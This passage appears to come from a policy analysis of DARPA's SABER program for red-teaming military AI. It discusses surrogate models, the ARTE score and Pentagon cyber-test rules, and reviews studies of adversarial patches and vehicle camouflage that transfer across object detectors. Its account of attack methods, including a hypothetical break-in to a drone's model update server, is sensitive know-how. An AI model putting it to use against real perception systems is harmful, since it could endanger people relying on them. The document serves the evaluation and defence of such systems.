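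Homemade surrogates also make it less likely that all the red team's attacks fail for the same reason. Suppose every performer uses the supplied surrogate, and an attack developed on it has a 60 percent chance of working on the target. If all the attacks succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is still 60 percent. Now suppose three performers each build a worse surrogate, which gives their attack only a 40 percent chance, and the attacks succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent.

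Both sets of numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the performers' independence, because performers who all start from the same public network and few datasets will make some of the same mistakes. But the calculation shows that a better surrogate for each performer can be worse for the team as a whole. DARPA also told bidders that it wanted attacks that work on a variety of systems (question 18), and performers who work on one model for months are unlikely to find such attacks.

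An attack developed on only one model can overfit to it. A supplied surrogate may have a quirk, such as a lidar map that leaves a gap behind the vehicle's roll bar, and the attack can come to depend on it without anyone noticing. Further work then improves the attack on the surrogate but not on the target. Young told DARPA that retraining a RACER model now takes a day instead of weeks. If the target is similar, the blue team could retrain it for the exercise site after the government has shipped the surrogate, and the performers would be working on an old version.

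Even a change in processing speed could matter. X-Racer took 500 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a map of safe ground, and the first RoadRunner model took 140. A vehicle moving at 10 meters per second covers 5 meters while X-Racer makes its map and 1.4 meters while RoadRunner does, so the performer may have to place a decoy differently for each.

Secrecy is another reason for performers to build their own surrogates. Each copy of a supplied surrogate is one more place from which someone could steal details of a military model, and the blue team's research groups may not want possible competitors to have a copy. DARPA expects that much of the research between events can be unclassified (question 90), and a surrogate made from public material would let people without clearances take part. This advantage may not last, because the surrogate may have to be classified once the performer adds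 facts from a Secret briefing.

If the performer builds a poor surrogate, the vehicle can look safer than it is. A foreign military with several years and a large budget could build a much better copy than a performer with four months and part of a $4 million contract. If the performer's attack fails, that is some evidence that the vehicle would withstand an enemy with similar time and money, but little evidence that it would withstand a stronger one.

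### Using both

The red team could develop attacks on surrogates it builds itself and use the supplied surrogate only to check them. Suppose attack A slows the homemade surrogate by 40 percent but the supplied one by only 15 percent, while attack B slows both by 25 percent. Attack A probably depends on something peculiar to the homemade surrogate, so attack B is the safer choice for the field.

The check works only if performers use it sparingly. A performer that revises an attack after every result from the supplied surrogate is in effect developing on it, and will eventually overfit to it. Machine learning researchers have the same problem when they test repeatedly on the same data. The government team could keep the supplied surrogate on its own computers, allow each performer a few submissions a month and return only a score. This would also limit how many people handle a classified model.

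The order also matters, because a performer that has examined the supplied surrogate can no longer build one as an uninformed enemy would. DARPA could ask performers to submit attacks developed on their own surrogates before it releases anything. It would then learn, at almost no extra cost, how well attacks based only on public information work, and the performers would lose only a few weeks with the better surrogate.

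The government can reduce overfitting further by supplying several surrogates. It could train four models with the same architecture on different parts of the data, hand out three and keep the fourth to check attacks against. An attack that works on all four is less likely to depend on the quirks of one training run, though it may still depend on the shared architecture.

Using both surrogates costs more than using one, and SABER has a limited budget. If DARPA can afford only one, it should supply the surrogate if it wants to find as many weaknesses as possible before the vehicle is fielded, or have performers build their own if it wants to estimate what an enemy could do today with no inside help.

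### How ARTE scores the two options

SABER's score, ARTE, is short for AI Red Team Effectiveness. The DARPA solicitation defines it as

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack, so a lower P means more damage. If the ground vehicle normally averages 10 meters per second and an attack slows it to 6, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, scaled between zero and one. The three θ values weight P, T and C by importance and sum to one. The score is the reciprocal of the weighted sum, so a quick, cheap and damaging attack gets a high score.

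In an example with invented values, the team with the supplied surrogate slows the vehicle to 60 percent of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.3. The team that builds its own surrogate finds a better attack and slows the vehicle to 50 percent, but it takes longer and spends more, so its T is 0.6 and its C is 0.7.

| | P | T | C | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
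| Supplied surrogate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.85 |
| Performer's own surrogate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| No attack at all | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, the team using the supplied surrogate does much better. With a weight of 0.8 on damage, the team that built its own does slightly better. If time and cost share the remaining weight equally, the order changes at a damage weight of about 0.78. The attacks are the same under either weighting, so a claim that one kind of surrogate is more effective means little without the weights. DARPA has not published them and may use different ones for the drone than for the ground vehicle.

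The last row of the table is more worrying. With equal weights, a team that does nothing scores 3.00 and beats both attacks, because inaction is free and takes no time. DARPA can avoid this by putting most of the weight on damage or by requiring a minimum amount of damage. Its slides show a "feasibility boundary" in a plot of P, T and C, which may be meant to exclude such cases, but DARPA does not explain there how it would draw the boundary.

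The slides have another problem in their version of P for the drone. They divide a negative metric, the mission failure rate, by a positive one, the mission success rate. Under that formula, a better attack would raise P and lower the team's score. The solicitation's definition, which divides the success rate under attack by the normal success rate, works properly and is presumably the one DARPA intends.

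The scores also depend on which costs DARPA counts. It told bidders to include their research costs, such as cloud computing, because these would affect ARTE (question 71), and it will measure the computing power a team uses (question 31). The cost of a surrogate that a performer builds therefore seems likely to count toward C. DARPA has not said whether the cost of a supplied surrogate would count. If it doesn't, a team given one would look cheaper partly because someone else paid for it, although a real enemy would have to pay for or capture its own copy.

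It is also unclear how DARPA would divide the cost of a surrogate among several attacks. Suppose the maximum cost used for scaling is $500,000. A $150,000 vehicle adds 0.3 to C if DARPA assigns the whole cost to one attack, but only 0.03 if it splits the cost evenly among ten. With equal weights, the two methods give weighted sums that differ by 0.09, enough to change the order of two similar attacks. DARPA plans to choose the scaling procedure after the baseline experiment in each exercise, so a performer deciding beforehand whether to buy a vehicle cannot work out how the purchase will affect the score.

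### Better information or better tools

DARPA expects ARTE to rise above its month-one baseline by 10 percent in month three of each exercise, 20 percent in month six and 40 percent in month nine. The slides list the 20 percent increase as a metric and the other two increases as goals, so it may be the one that counts formally. DARPA intends these figures to measure the performers' progress, but a team can reach all three with its original tools if it learns enough about the target.

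Suppose the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that in month one the red team slows the vehicle from 10 meters per second to 8, with T and C at 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.72 and ARTE is 1.39. If time and cost stay the same, the team meets the three targets by slowing the vehicle to 7.2, 6.5 and 5.4 meters per second. Suppose the government then tells the team the resolution at which the model processes its images. The team enlarges the pattern on its patch so that it survives when the images are shrunk to that resolution, and prints it with the same software. If the new patch slows the vehicle to 6.5, the team has achieved the 20 percent increase without anyone improving a tool.

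Information can also raise the score by saving time and money, without any extra damage. If the team no longer has to try a dozen designs, T and C might each fall from 0.4 to 0.1. With the same weights, ARTE would rise by 9 percent, just short of the first target. With equal weights, it would rise by 60 percent and pass all three targets, though the vehicle would still drive at 8 meters per second.

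A surrogate supplied after the baseline experiment has the same effect, because some of the improvement in month three will come from having something better to practice on. Performers have good reason to welcome this, since DARPA measures them by the increase, and the later targets are easier to reach if the red team knows less in month one.

To separate the two causes, DARPA would have to test old and new tools at both levels of information. The government team would keep a working copy of its month-one tools and write down exactly what the red team knew at the time. Later, it would run four combinations on the same terrain. They might come out like this, again with invented numbers, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and T and C held at 0.4:

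| | Month-one information | Added information |
|---|---|---|
| Month-one tools | 8.0 m/s, ARTE 1.39 | 6.5 m/s, ARTE 1.67 |
| New tools | 7.0 m/s, ARTE 1.56 | 5.0 m/s, ARTE 2.08 |

The score rises by 50 percent from the first combination to the last, well past the final target. The new tools alone raise it by only 12.5 percent, and the added information alone by 20 percent. The tools alone slow the vehicle by 1.0 meter per second and the information alone by 1.5, but together they slow it by 3.0, which is 0.5 more than the sum. This extra slowing, which can't be seen from the overall increase in ARTE, comes from tools that make better use of what the team has learned. DARPA should be especially interested in this effect, because the toolkit is supposed to take in new information as it arrives.

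The low-information runs in the left-hand column are hard to carry out once the red team has the added information. DARPA could assign them to a separate crew that has the new tools but only the month-one briefing, though that would restrict sharing within the red team. Swapping in a newly trained model could fit into an exercise if retraining really takes only a day, as Young claims for RACER, but the red team would still know the cameras and the architecture. If the blue team only adapts the old model to new terrain, the old weights may still be an excellent surrogate for the new ones.

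DARPA would also need about 36 runs on each side of a comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average speed difference of 1 meter per second at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the vehicle's speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 meters per second. Every run in the table counts toward both comparisons (old tools against new, and less information against more), so 72 runs would be enough for the two average effects. That is about ten a day in a seven-day experiment, before allowing for rain, repairs and changes of light. Measuring the joint effect with any precision would take many more runs.

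The government team could do part of this work on a surrogate. It could run the old and new tools thousands of times against a stored model, at each level of information, and then test on the vehicle only the comparisons that look closest. The team would still need those vehicle tests, because an attack that confuses the stored model may not slow the vehicle by the same amount.

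## How Pentagon cyber tests inform their red teams

DARPA modeled SABER's approach on tests that the Pentagon already runs on networks and weapon software. In its slides for bidders, DARPA divides those cyber tests into six phases. In the first four, testers study the security requirements, map the attack surface (every point where an attacker could get in), work with the developers to find vulnerabilities, and attack the system while it is still in development. The last two phases are operational tests, with real users and realistic conditions. Testers first work with the system's owners to find ways in, which is called the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, and then a red team acts as the enemy in the adversarial assessment.

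A DARPA slide lines up AI testing with the six phases of Pentagon cyber testing, but DARPA could fill in only three phases for AI. It called the third "isolated" vulnerability identification, where the cyber version is "cooperative". A second slide shows the sequence DARPA wants for AI, with all six phases and "isolated" changed to "cooperative". A cyber red team begins the adversarial assessment after other testers have examined the system with its owners' help. SABER's contractors may start out knowing much less about their target, because DARPA has promised them only general information and no back-and-forth with the blue team.

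The slides cite a guidebook that the Department of Defense published in February 2020, and the department has since rewritten its guidance. A third version of the guidebook came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) now contains the main rules for operational tests and canceled a 2018 memorandum on cyber test procedures. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, contains the main rules for tests during development. It took effect on February 25, 2026, a few weeks after the first SABER contracts began.

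### What the attackers know at each stage

In its 2024 survivability manual, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), calls the two kinds of test cooperative and adversarial.

| | Cooperative test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defeat the system's protections and find flaws that could stop a mission | Find such flaws while a unit carries out its mission under attack |
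| Conditions | The owner and the testers agree on them | The testers imitate an enemy and its capabilities |
| Scale | From a single component to several connected systems | From an early version of the system to several connected systems |
| Repetition | For every acquisition decision | Depends on how the department is buying the system |

The testers can learn a great deal about the system before either test. The Department of Defense tells planners to use the manufacturer's contract to secure access to design details, source code, fault analyses and supply chain information. Planners should also get access to the manufacturer's laboratories and development networks. They use this information in a risk assessment of how an attack on each part of the system could affect a mission. For tests during development, the Department of War also requires them to consider current intelligence, known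 vulnerabilities and earlier test results, and to play out possible attacks with operators and design engineers.

Findings from the cooperative stage can then pass to the adversarial one. In operational tests, the test agency must use known and newly discovered vulnerabilities to try to disrupt critical functions while users are conducting missions. The red team helps plan the test, so it presumably sees much of what the planners see. The rules for developmental tests are more explicit and require the team to review all earlier cyber test reports when it prepares an event. The team may not leave out a component just because it is already known to fail. The risk assessment is supposed to inform later tests without limiting them, so the team can also look for flaws that nobody has listed.

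Lack of time is one reason for sharing so much. The 2026 manual tells testers to use adversarial tactics collaboratively, to make the best use of limited testing periods. Suppose an enemy could study a drone's network for six months, while the red team has five days. If the team spends three days mapping the network by itself, it has two left for the attack. A good report from the cooperative stage might cut the mapping to half a day, leaving four and a half. The report substitutes for months of enemy reconnaissance, and a test without it could make the network look safer than it is.

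A well-informed red team may also find a route that no enemy would have found. The survivability manual addresses realism mainly through the team's behavior, requiring the test to represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, as validated by intelligence. A cyber team can know the whole network and still use only a particular enemy's techniques, and the organizers can check its logs afterwards.

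This works less well for AI. Nobody can tell by looking at a printed patch whether its designers had the model's weights, so the organizers would have to control what the designers know. Red teams also have less enemy behavior to imitate because, according to DARPA's slides, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. The survivability manual lets planners consider families of threats when they lack details of a specific one, but for AI they may have to guess which threats belong in a family.

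### Starting positions and rules of engagement

A cyber red team sometimes starts inside the network. Under the 2026 manual, test planners should describe attacks by outsiders and insiders, including attacks through the supply chain, over radio frequencies and by physical break-in. For a drone's AI, an insider might be a technician who can reach the training database, while a supply chain attacker might sell the developer aerial photographs. The technician could know the retraining schedule, but the seller probably wouldn't, so what the team should know depends on where it starts.

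Organizers can use a white card to let the team proceed as if it had achieved something it has not, such as stealing an administrator's password. The manual requires the test report to describe the use of white cards along with the evidence of success.

DARPA wants SABER to run white-box trials but will not give the red team the weights in advance. SABER could use white cards to solve this problem. The red team would first try to steal the weights. If it failed, the organizers would record the failure and the time spent, then hand over the weights by white card. DARPA would learn how hard the weights are to steal and how much damage the team can do with them. It would have to report the two results separately, because a team that needed the card has not shown that an enemy could get the weights and do the same damage.

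When a full attack is too risky, testers can also try its steps in separate events, as long as the combined data is equivalent to data from a single test. For example, if the team steals the weights 30 percent of the time in one event, and a patch designed with the weights works 80 percent of the time in another, multiplying the two gives a 24 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if the theft takes three days and the patch takes four to design and print, the team cannot finish the attack in a five-day exercise. Testers would miss this unless they added up the times.

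Before a developmental test, the reviewers examine the rules of engagement, an agreement between the system's owner and the test team. It includes a strike list of approved targets and a do-not-strike list. For a drone, the strike list might include the server that sends new models to the aircraft, and the do-not-strike list might include the flight controls and the airfield's network. The test plan also sets out how freely the team may move inside the system, and the manual favors wide freedom except where safety, law or another authority limits it.

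A strike list also gives the team advance information. A team that reads "model update server" on the list knows that the drone receives its models over a network, and may drop plans to tamper with memory cards. Organizers who want to test an uninformed team could describe the permitted targets in general terms and have a controller stop attacks on anything else. SABER already has a general rule of this kind, which bans direct attacks on the vehicle's steering.

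### The manual on AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack, including cyber attack. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, and its scope includes the small classifiers and detectors that SABER plans to attack. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, such as a military chatbot, until test procedures for them mature.

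Live-fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation, and extraction attacks on the AI. Interrogation means querying the system to learn about it. This requires at least black-box access, so testers who follow the manual cannot do all their testing at the hidden-box level. The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes ordinary data processing better than an attack. The 2026 cyber manual is clearer, telling testers to consider "model extraction attacks", the usual term for copying or reconstructing a model.

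At the Department of Defense, the program manager must give the test organizations access to the AI model's training data and technical specifications. Those organizations are also supposed to help write contracts that secure access to the model's architectures, trained parameters, training settings and the developer's computing environment. Together these amount to white-box access. But the stated purpose of the contract terms is to let testers check the developer's performance results, and the test organizations may or may not pass their access on to a red team.

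Some of the manual's secrecy rules keep information from developers, whereas in SABER, DARPA withholds information from the attackers. Testers must keep an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developer's data, and they may not show it to the developer. This stops developers from tuning a model to the test. The dataset should include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. An AI security test could do both, by withholding details of the model from the attackers and details of the attacks from the developers.

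In March 2025, three months after the manual took effect, DARPA told bidders that the phases for AI security red teaming did not exist. The Department of Defense had also just published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). DARPA's statement could still be true, because the manual requires certain attacks but gives no phase-by-phase procedure for carrying them out. DARPA also complained that no defense organization had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that these teams had no suitable test ground. Cyber red teams have their own instruction, and those that operate on the department's networks need certification by the National Security Agency.

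### When a replica replaces the live system

Cyber testers practice and sometimes test on several kinds of replica. A cyber range is a closed environment where they can recreate a system's computers and network traffic. A system integration laboratory connects real components on benches, and a hardware-in-the-loop facility feeds simulated signals to real hardware. A digital twin is a software model of a particular system that its owner updates as the real one changes.

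Planners must use a range instead of a live operational system when they see a risk to safety, a risk of losing data or capability, or an unacceptable effect on a mission. The Department of War also recommends replicas early in development and for office and cloud networks. For vehicles and aircraft, it wants the team to have direct access to the real system when possible, set up as realistically as possible. By that standard, a SABER contractor would eventually practice on the vehicle itself.

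Replicas also let a team try attacks that would wreck the original system. The team can erase a replica's storage, restore it and try again the same afternoon. Testing on a closed range requires neither the security authorization needed for a live network nor a certified cyber red team, so more people can take part and they can start sooner.

The Pentagon makes a firmer commitment to replicas than DARPA, whose wording is "may provide". Program managers must pay for representative test environments throughout a system's life. The planners' contract terms are supposed to cover government access to the manufacturer's digital twins and laboratories, and the delivery of digital twins, digital models or other cyber test assets. A manufacturer that wants to sell the system has a reason to agree to these terms. SABER's blue team is only lending its vehicles, so DARPA may have less power to demand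 a copy.

Before a simulation can replace a live survivability test, officials must verify, validate and accredit it. Verification checks that the simulation matches its specifications, and validation checks that it resembles the real system closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that purpose. Under the 2024 manual, the checks for AI focus on how faithfully the simulated environment represents the system's performance and surroundings. Testers must also record the hardware and software versions, and consider whether compressing or converting a model for another device has changed it.

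A replica can pass a performance check and still be poorly suited to developing attacks. If the real detector and its replica each find 95 of the same 100 trucks, they must agree on at least 90. Their gradients could still be poorly aligned, and then little of an attack's effect would carry over from the replica to the real detector. Validation for a red team should therefore include attacks, for example by running the same 20 patches on both models and reporting how many work on each.

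The cyber manual requires simulation teams to verify the weaknesses they find in simulation using data from tests on the real system. That comparison comes too late for a red team that has already spent months on the replica, so the government could run a few standard attacks on both the replica and the real system before it hands the replica over.

### A practice run on a digital twin

To see how the rules would work for AI, suppose a manufacturer delivers a digital twin of a reconnaissance drone, including its model update server and version 12 of its object detector. The red team has eight weeks with the twin and one week with the drone, and must hide a parked truck from the detector. The numbers are invented.

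The team finds a flaw in the update server and uses it to install a damaged model. The first dozen attempts crash the server, which would be unacceptable on the live network but does little harm on the twin. Other team members design 20 printed patches that hide the truck from the simulated drone. Before the live test, the owner approves the server and the detector as targets and puts the flight controls off limits.

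On the first day with the drone, the team confirms that the real server runs the same software version, and the break-in works. Only 11 of the 20 patches hide the truck. According to the configuration record, the developers retrained the detector a week earlier and the drone is now running version 13, which may explain the failures.

The retraining may have caused the failures, or the twin may have misrepresented sunlight, camera blur or the patches' printed colors. To find out, the team asks the owner to load version 12 onto the drone and flies the same routes past the same patches.

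| Where the team tries the 20 patches | Patches that hide the truck |
|---|---|
| Digital twin, version 12 | 20 |
| Real drone, version 12 | 18 |
| Real drone, version 13 | 11 |

If the weather stayed much the same, the twin's inaccuracies account for two of the lost patches and the retraining accounts for seven. These counts are rough, because 11 successes in 20 is consistent with a true success rate of about 34 to 74 percent. Still, the team can use the middle row to avoid blaming the twin for a change in the model.

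Existing rules would make this comparison possible. The 2024 AI manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models, including during a test, and to track model versions. Testers must also support a fielded system's ability to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The cyber manual requires the report to list any differences between the planned configuration and the one tested.

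### Software patches and retrained models

Ordinary software also changes between practice and test, and the cyber manual lists new releases among the reasons to reassess a system. But an engineer can compare two versions of a program to see whether the vulnerable lines have changed. If they haven't, the old attack will probably still work. Retraining a model can slightly change millions of weights, and reading them will not show which adversarial patches have stopped working. The 2024 manual says the same training data can produce different models in different runs, so even without new data, a retrained model may respond differently to an attack.

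The rules of engagement, white cards and version records should carry over to AI with few changes, and so should replicas of servers, databases and networks. A replica of the model needs more care. The organizers could freeze the model from the day they deliver the replica until the test ends. This would give the team a fair trial and produce a cleaner result, but it would also hide any protection the drone gets from frequent retraining. If the organizers let the developers update the model instead, they should keep the old version for comparison, as in the practice run.

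Checking repairs is harder too. Pentagon cyber testers find a flaw, wait for the developer to fix it, and test again. Suppose the drone's developers fix the detector by adding pictures of the 11 successful patches to its training data. All 11 may then fail, even though a patch with a slightly different pattern would still hide the truck. To test the repair, the red team has to design new patches against the repaired model, so it needs a new replica or new information after every repair.

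The red team could apply the rule on independent test data in an easier first check, by giving the developers six of the 11 successful patches and keeping the other five secret. If the repaired detector finds the truck under the six but misses it under four of the other five, the developers have mostly trained it to recognize particular patches. The developers would not learn about five known weaknesses until the retest is over, so this check makes more sense for a prototype than for a drone that soldiers are already flying.

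## Attacks on vision systems prepared on stand-in models

No results from SABER's vehicles are public yet, so the best evidence on how well a stand-in can replace the real target comes from attacks on other vision systems. For the Defense Department, the nonprofit research organization RAND studied attacks on military AI in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The report examines which attacks an enemy could carry out, what the enemy would need to know, how well the attacks would work, and whether combining several sensors would stop them.

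In the scenario, the US military is using cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept communications to look for a valuable enemy asset. People can examine only a small part of the data, so AI searches it and analysts check what the AI flags. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies, partly because the attacker has to know so much about the target. They also acknowledged that many of their experiments assumed white-box access and digital delivery, the best case for an attacker. This makes their negative results more convincing, since a patch that fails even when its designers have the model will probably fail without it. Their successful attacks are weaker evidence of what a real enemy could do.

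### What each fact was worth

One of RAND's experiments varied what the attacker knew. The researchers trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, until it classified 73 percent of test images correctly. They then attacked it by digitally changing the images' pixels, testing five levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
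|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

Zhang and colleagues call the last case black-box, but the attacker never queries the target, so it corresponds to hidden-box access. Even this attacker achieved 85 percent of the white-box effect. Compared with knowing neither the architecture nor the training data, knowing only the architecture added 3 points, knowing only the training data added 2, and knowing both added 8. A briefing that gives one of the two may therefore help much less than half as much as a briefing that gives both. But the differences are small, and the researchers give a single figure for each attack with no margin of error.

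Knowledge of the target also had little room to improve the attack in this experiment, because the least informed attack had already brought the model's accuracy close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. A weaker attack might have shown a larger gap between the informed and uninformed attackers.

The surrogates may also have been unusually good. The researchers suggest that the attacker's model came out close to the target because CIFAR-10's images are so alike. They write that the target had 64 hidden layers and the mismatched surrogate 32, but a note describes a three-layer network, so the two may have differed only in the width of their layers. When the researchers blurred the surrogate's training images to imitate a different camera, the attack lost another 2 points. Blurring is a mild mismatch compared with training a surrogate on Chinese roads to attack a vehicle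 in an American desert.

RAND advised the department to protect model weights and training data first. Putting training data ahead of architecture makes sense because an attacker without the data has to collect and label its own, though the accuracy figures do not support that order. SABER's score counts time and cost, so information about the target that barely increases the damage could still help a team considerably.

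The researchers also tested a defense in which the owner trains several models, deploys one and replaces it if someone steals the weights. When they split the data three ways, the models were 10 to 12 percent accurate under the uninformed attack, compared with 18 percent for a model trained on all the data. If SABER's organizers swap in a new model to test an uninformed team, they should train it on as much data as the old one. Otherwise, the new model may be easier to fool for reasons unrelated to what the team knows.

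Shuffling the pixels before they reached the model made the attacks much less effective, whatever the attacker knew about the model, but it also lowered its accuracy by 20 percent. A team that knows the architecture but not how the system prepares its images could still be poorly informed.

### A Jeep in the desert

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep Wrangler from a drone flying at up to 400 feet. They used three Faster R-CNN object detectors, each trained on different images. They had full knowledge of all three and designed printable patches to stop the detectors from finding vehicles. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero.

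Outdoors, the patches worked only at some heights. At 100 feet, they could make a detector identify the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. The researchers had the target models, so a poor surrogate cannot explain the difference between the digital and outdoor results.

The detectors' limitations complicate the comparison. Two were not meant for desert scenes, none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. They still located the Jeep most of the time.

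RAND concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft could take a patch the size of a football field, which would suit only targets that rarely move. This applies less to SABER's ground vehicle, whose cameras may pass within a few meters of a patch. The camera's lens matters as well as the aircraft's height, because a longer lens would make both the Jeep and the patch larger in the image.

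The researchers add that at 30 frames a second, a patch that works in 99 percent of video frames would still reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the detections would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

In RAND's audio experiment, an unsuitable surrogate may have made the attack look weak. The researchers altered speech to fool a transcription model, then played it to a model that identifies speakers. The speaker model's accuracy fell from 82 to 70 percent, while static reduced it to 56 percent and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. The researchers took this as evidence that crude tricks beat adversarial attacks even in the attacker's best case. But they had designed the attack against a model that did a different job, so the result is weak evidence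 of how well an attack designed for the speaker model would work.

### When the detector has a different architecture

Later researchers have measured transfer on vehicle detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed a paint pattern for a simulated Audi using one surrogate, YOLOv3, and tested it on five other detectors. Developers had trained all six on the same public photographs, the COCO dataset, so the detectors differed mainly in architecture. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the car and lower when it makes false detections.

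| Detector | Normal car | Camouflaged car | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (the surrogate) | 90.2 | 2.2 | 98% |
| DETR | 97.6 | 6.3 | 94% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 14.6 | 85% |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 22.7 | 76% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 28.1 | 71% |
| PVT | 90.4 | 28.3 | 69% |

The attack did the most damage when its designers had full knowledge of the target, but it also worked well on detectors they had not used. Model names were a poor guide to how well it transferred. It did less damage to YOLOX, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, than to DETR, a transformer with a very different design.

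The attack method mattered even more than the match between models. FCA, a method from 2022, left YOLOv3 with a score of 52.6 even when prepared with full knowledge of that detector. The newer method left every detector it wasn't prepared on with a score below 29. A red team can therefore do more damage with a better method, even if it prepares on the wrong model, than with an older method and the right model.

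Transfer can also be much weaker. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), scores across several YOLO versions were on average about 37 percent lower than with reference patterns. Reference patterns are a stricter baseline than a normal car because unusual paint may confuse a detector without any optimization. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed for image classifiers lowered five object detectors' scores by only 8 to 9 percent. Adding noise to the images made the losses much larger, but the paper did not test noise alone, so the patches may have contributed little to the increase.

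### Matching the training data or the architecture

The tests on cars changed the architecture but not the training data. The best evidence for comparing the two comes from deepfake detectors, vision models that classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They attacked the detectors by digitally altering 2,000 fake images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

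Every detector served as both surrogate and target, which gave 3,540 pairs of different models. An attack counted as a success if the target accepted as real a fake it had recognized before the attack. Averaged over the possible surrogates, AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, succeeded 7.2 percent of the time. CW-EOT, which optimizes each change over small rotations, shifts and rescalings, averaged 19.5 percent.

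Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs that shared a property with similar pairs that did not. For AutoAttack, sharing the exact architecture raised the success rate most, by 22.3 percentage points. For CW-EOT, sharing the kind of pretraining raised it by 21.3 points and sharing the training data by 19.0, both more than sharing the architecture did.

The most useful information about a target therefore depends partly on the red team's tools. CW-EOT is closer to the methods researchers use to design physical patches, which also optimize over many simulated views. This suggests that SABER's patch designers might gain more from a sample of the target's training images than from the name of its architecture. The evidence is indirect, since these tests involved no printed patches and used images of faces instead of terrain.

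### Several surrogates together

A team that knows neither the target's architecture nor its fake training images can use many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues tested this by excluding every surrogate that had the target's architecture or its complete set of fake training images. For each picture, they counted the target as fooled if at least one attack from the remaining surrogates worked. The average success rate was 64.5 percent.

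This overstates what a team could expect from a single attempt. After the exclusions, 30 or 40 surrogates and two attack methods remained for each target, so it had to withstand 60 or 80 altered versions of every picture. A hidden-box team would not know which version to use, whereas a black-box team could try them all and keep one that worked.

The 64.5 percent is also low for 60 attempts. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of working, at least one would work on about 95 percent of the pictures, so the attempts evidently tend to succeed or fail together. If the same is true of SABER's performers, building separate surrogates will protect the red team less against total failure than it would if their results were independent.

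Another approach is to design one attack against several surrogates at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used four detectors to design camouflage for a simulated car. They chose detectors whose gradients pointed in different directions, measured by the cosine between gradients, which also governs how well an attack transfers from one model to another. They then tested the camouflage on other detectors and on a printed 1:18 scale model. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50 percent.

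| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Unseen convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Unseen transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The attack worked slightly better on the unfamiliar detectors than on its own surrogates. The surrogates may simply have been harder to fool, so this doesn't show that lacking access to the target helps. But with four varied surrogates, the attackers lost little by not having it.

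The camouflage transferred far worse when Liu and colleagues used two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, than when they used two dissimilar ones. Adding a third and then a fourth surrogate improved the results each time, but a fifth added almost nothing because the first four already covered most of its gradients.

With a single surrogate, by contrast, similarity to the target helps. Swin-T, a transformer, was a better surrogate for convolutional detectors than YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional, because Swin-T's gradients were closer to theirs. A performer that can't measure its target's gradients can't tell in advance which surrogate is closest, so buying or training several dissimilar models is a sensible precaution.

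### Distance, angle and light

An attack that works on a surrogate in the laboratory can fail in the field because the target model is different or the scene looks different. Liang and colleagues varied these one at a time in their simulator, so we can compare how much each one weakens the attack. The first three rows below are for YOLOv3, so the attackers had full knowledge of the model. Lower scores mean a more effective attack.

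| What changed | Range of scores for the camouflaged car |
|---|---|
| Distance, from 5 to 15 meters | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Weather and time of day | 1.9 to 5.3 |
| Camera elevation, from 0 to 60 degrees | 0 to 12.5 |
| Detector (the five that were not the surrogate) | 6.3 to 28.3 |

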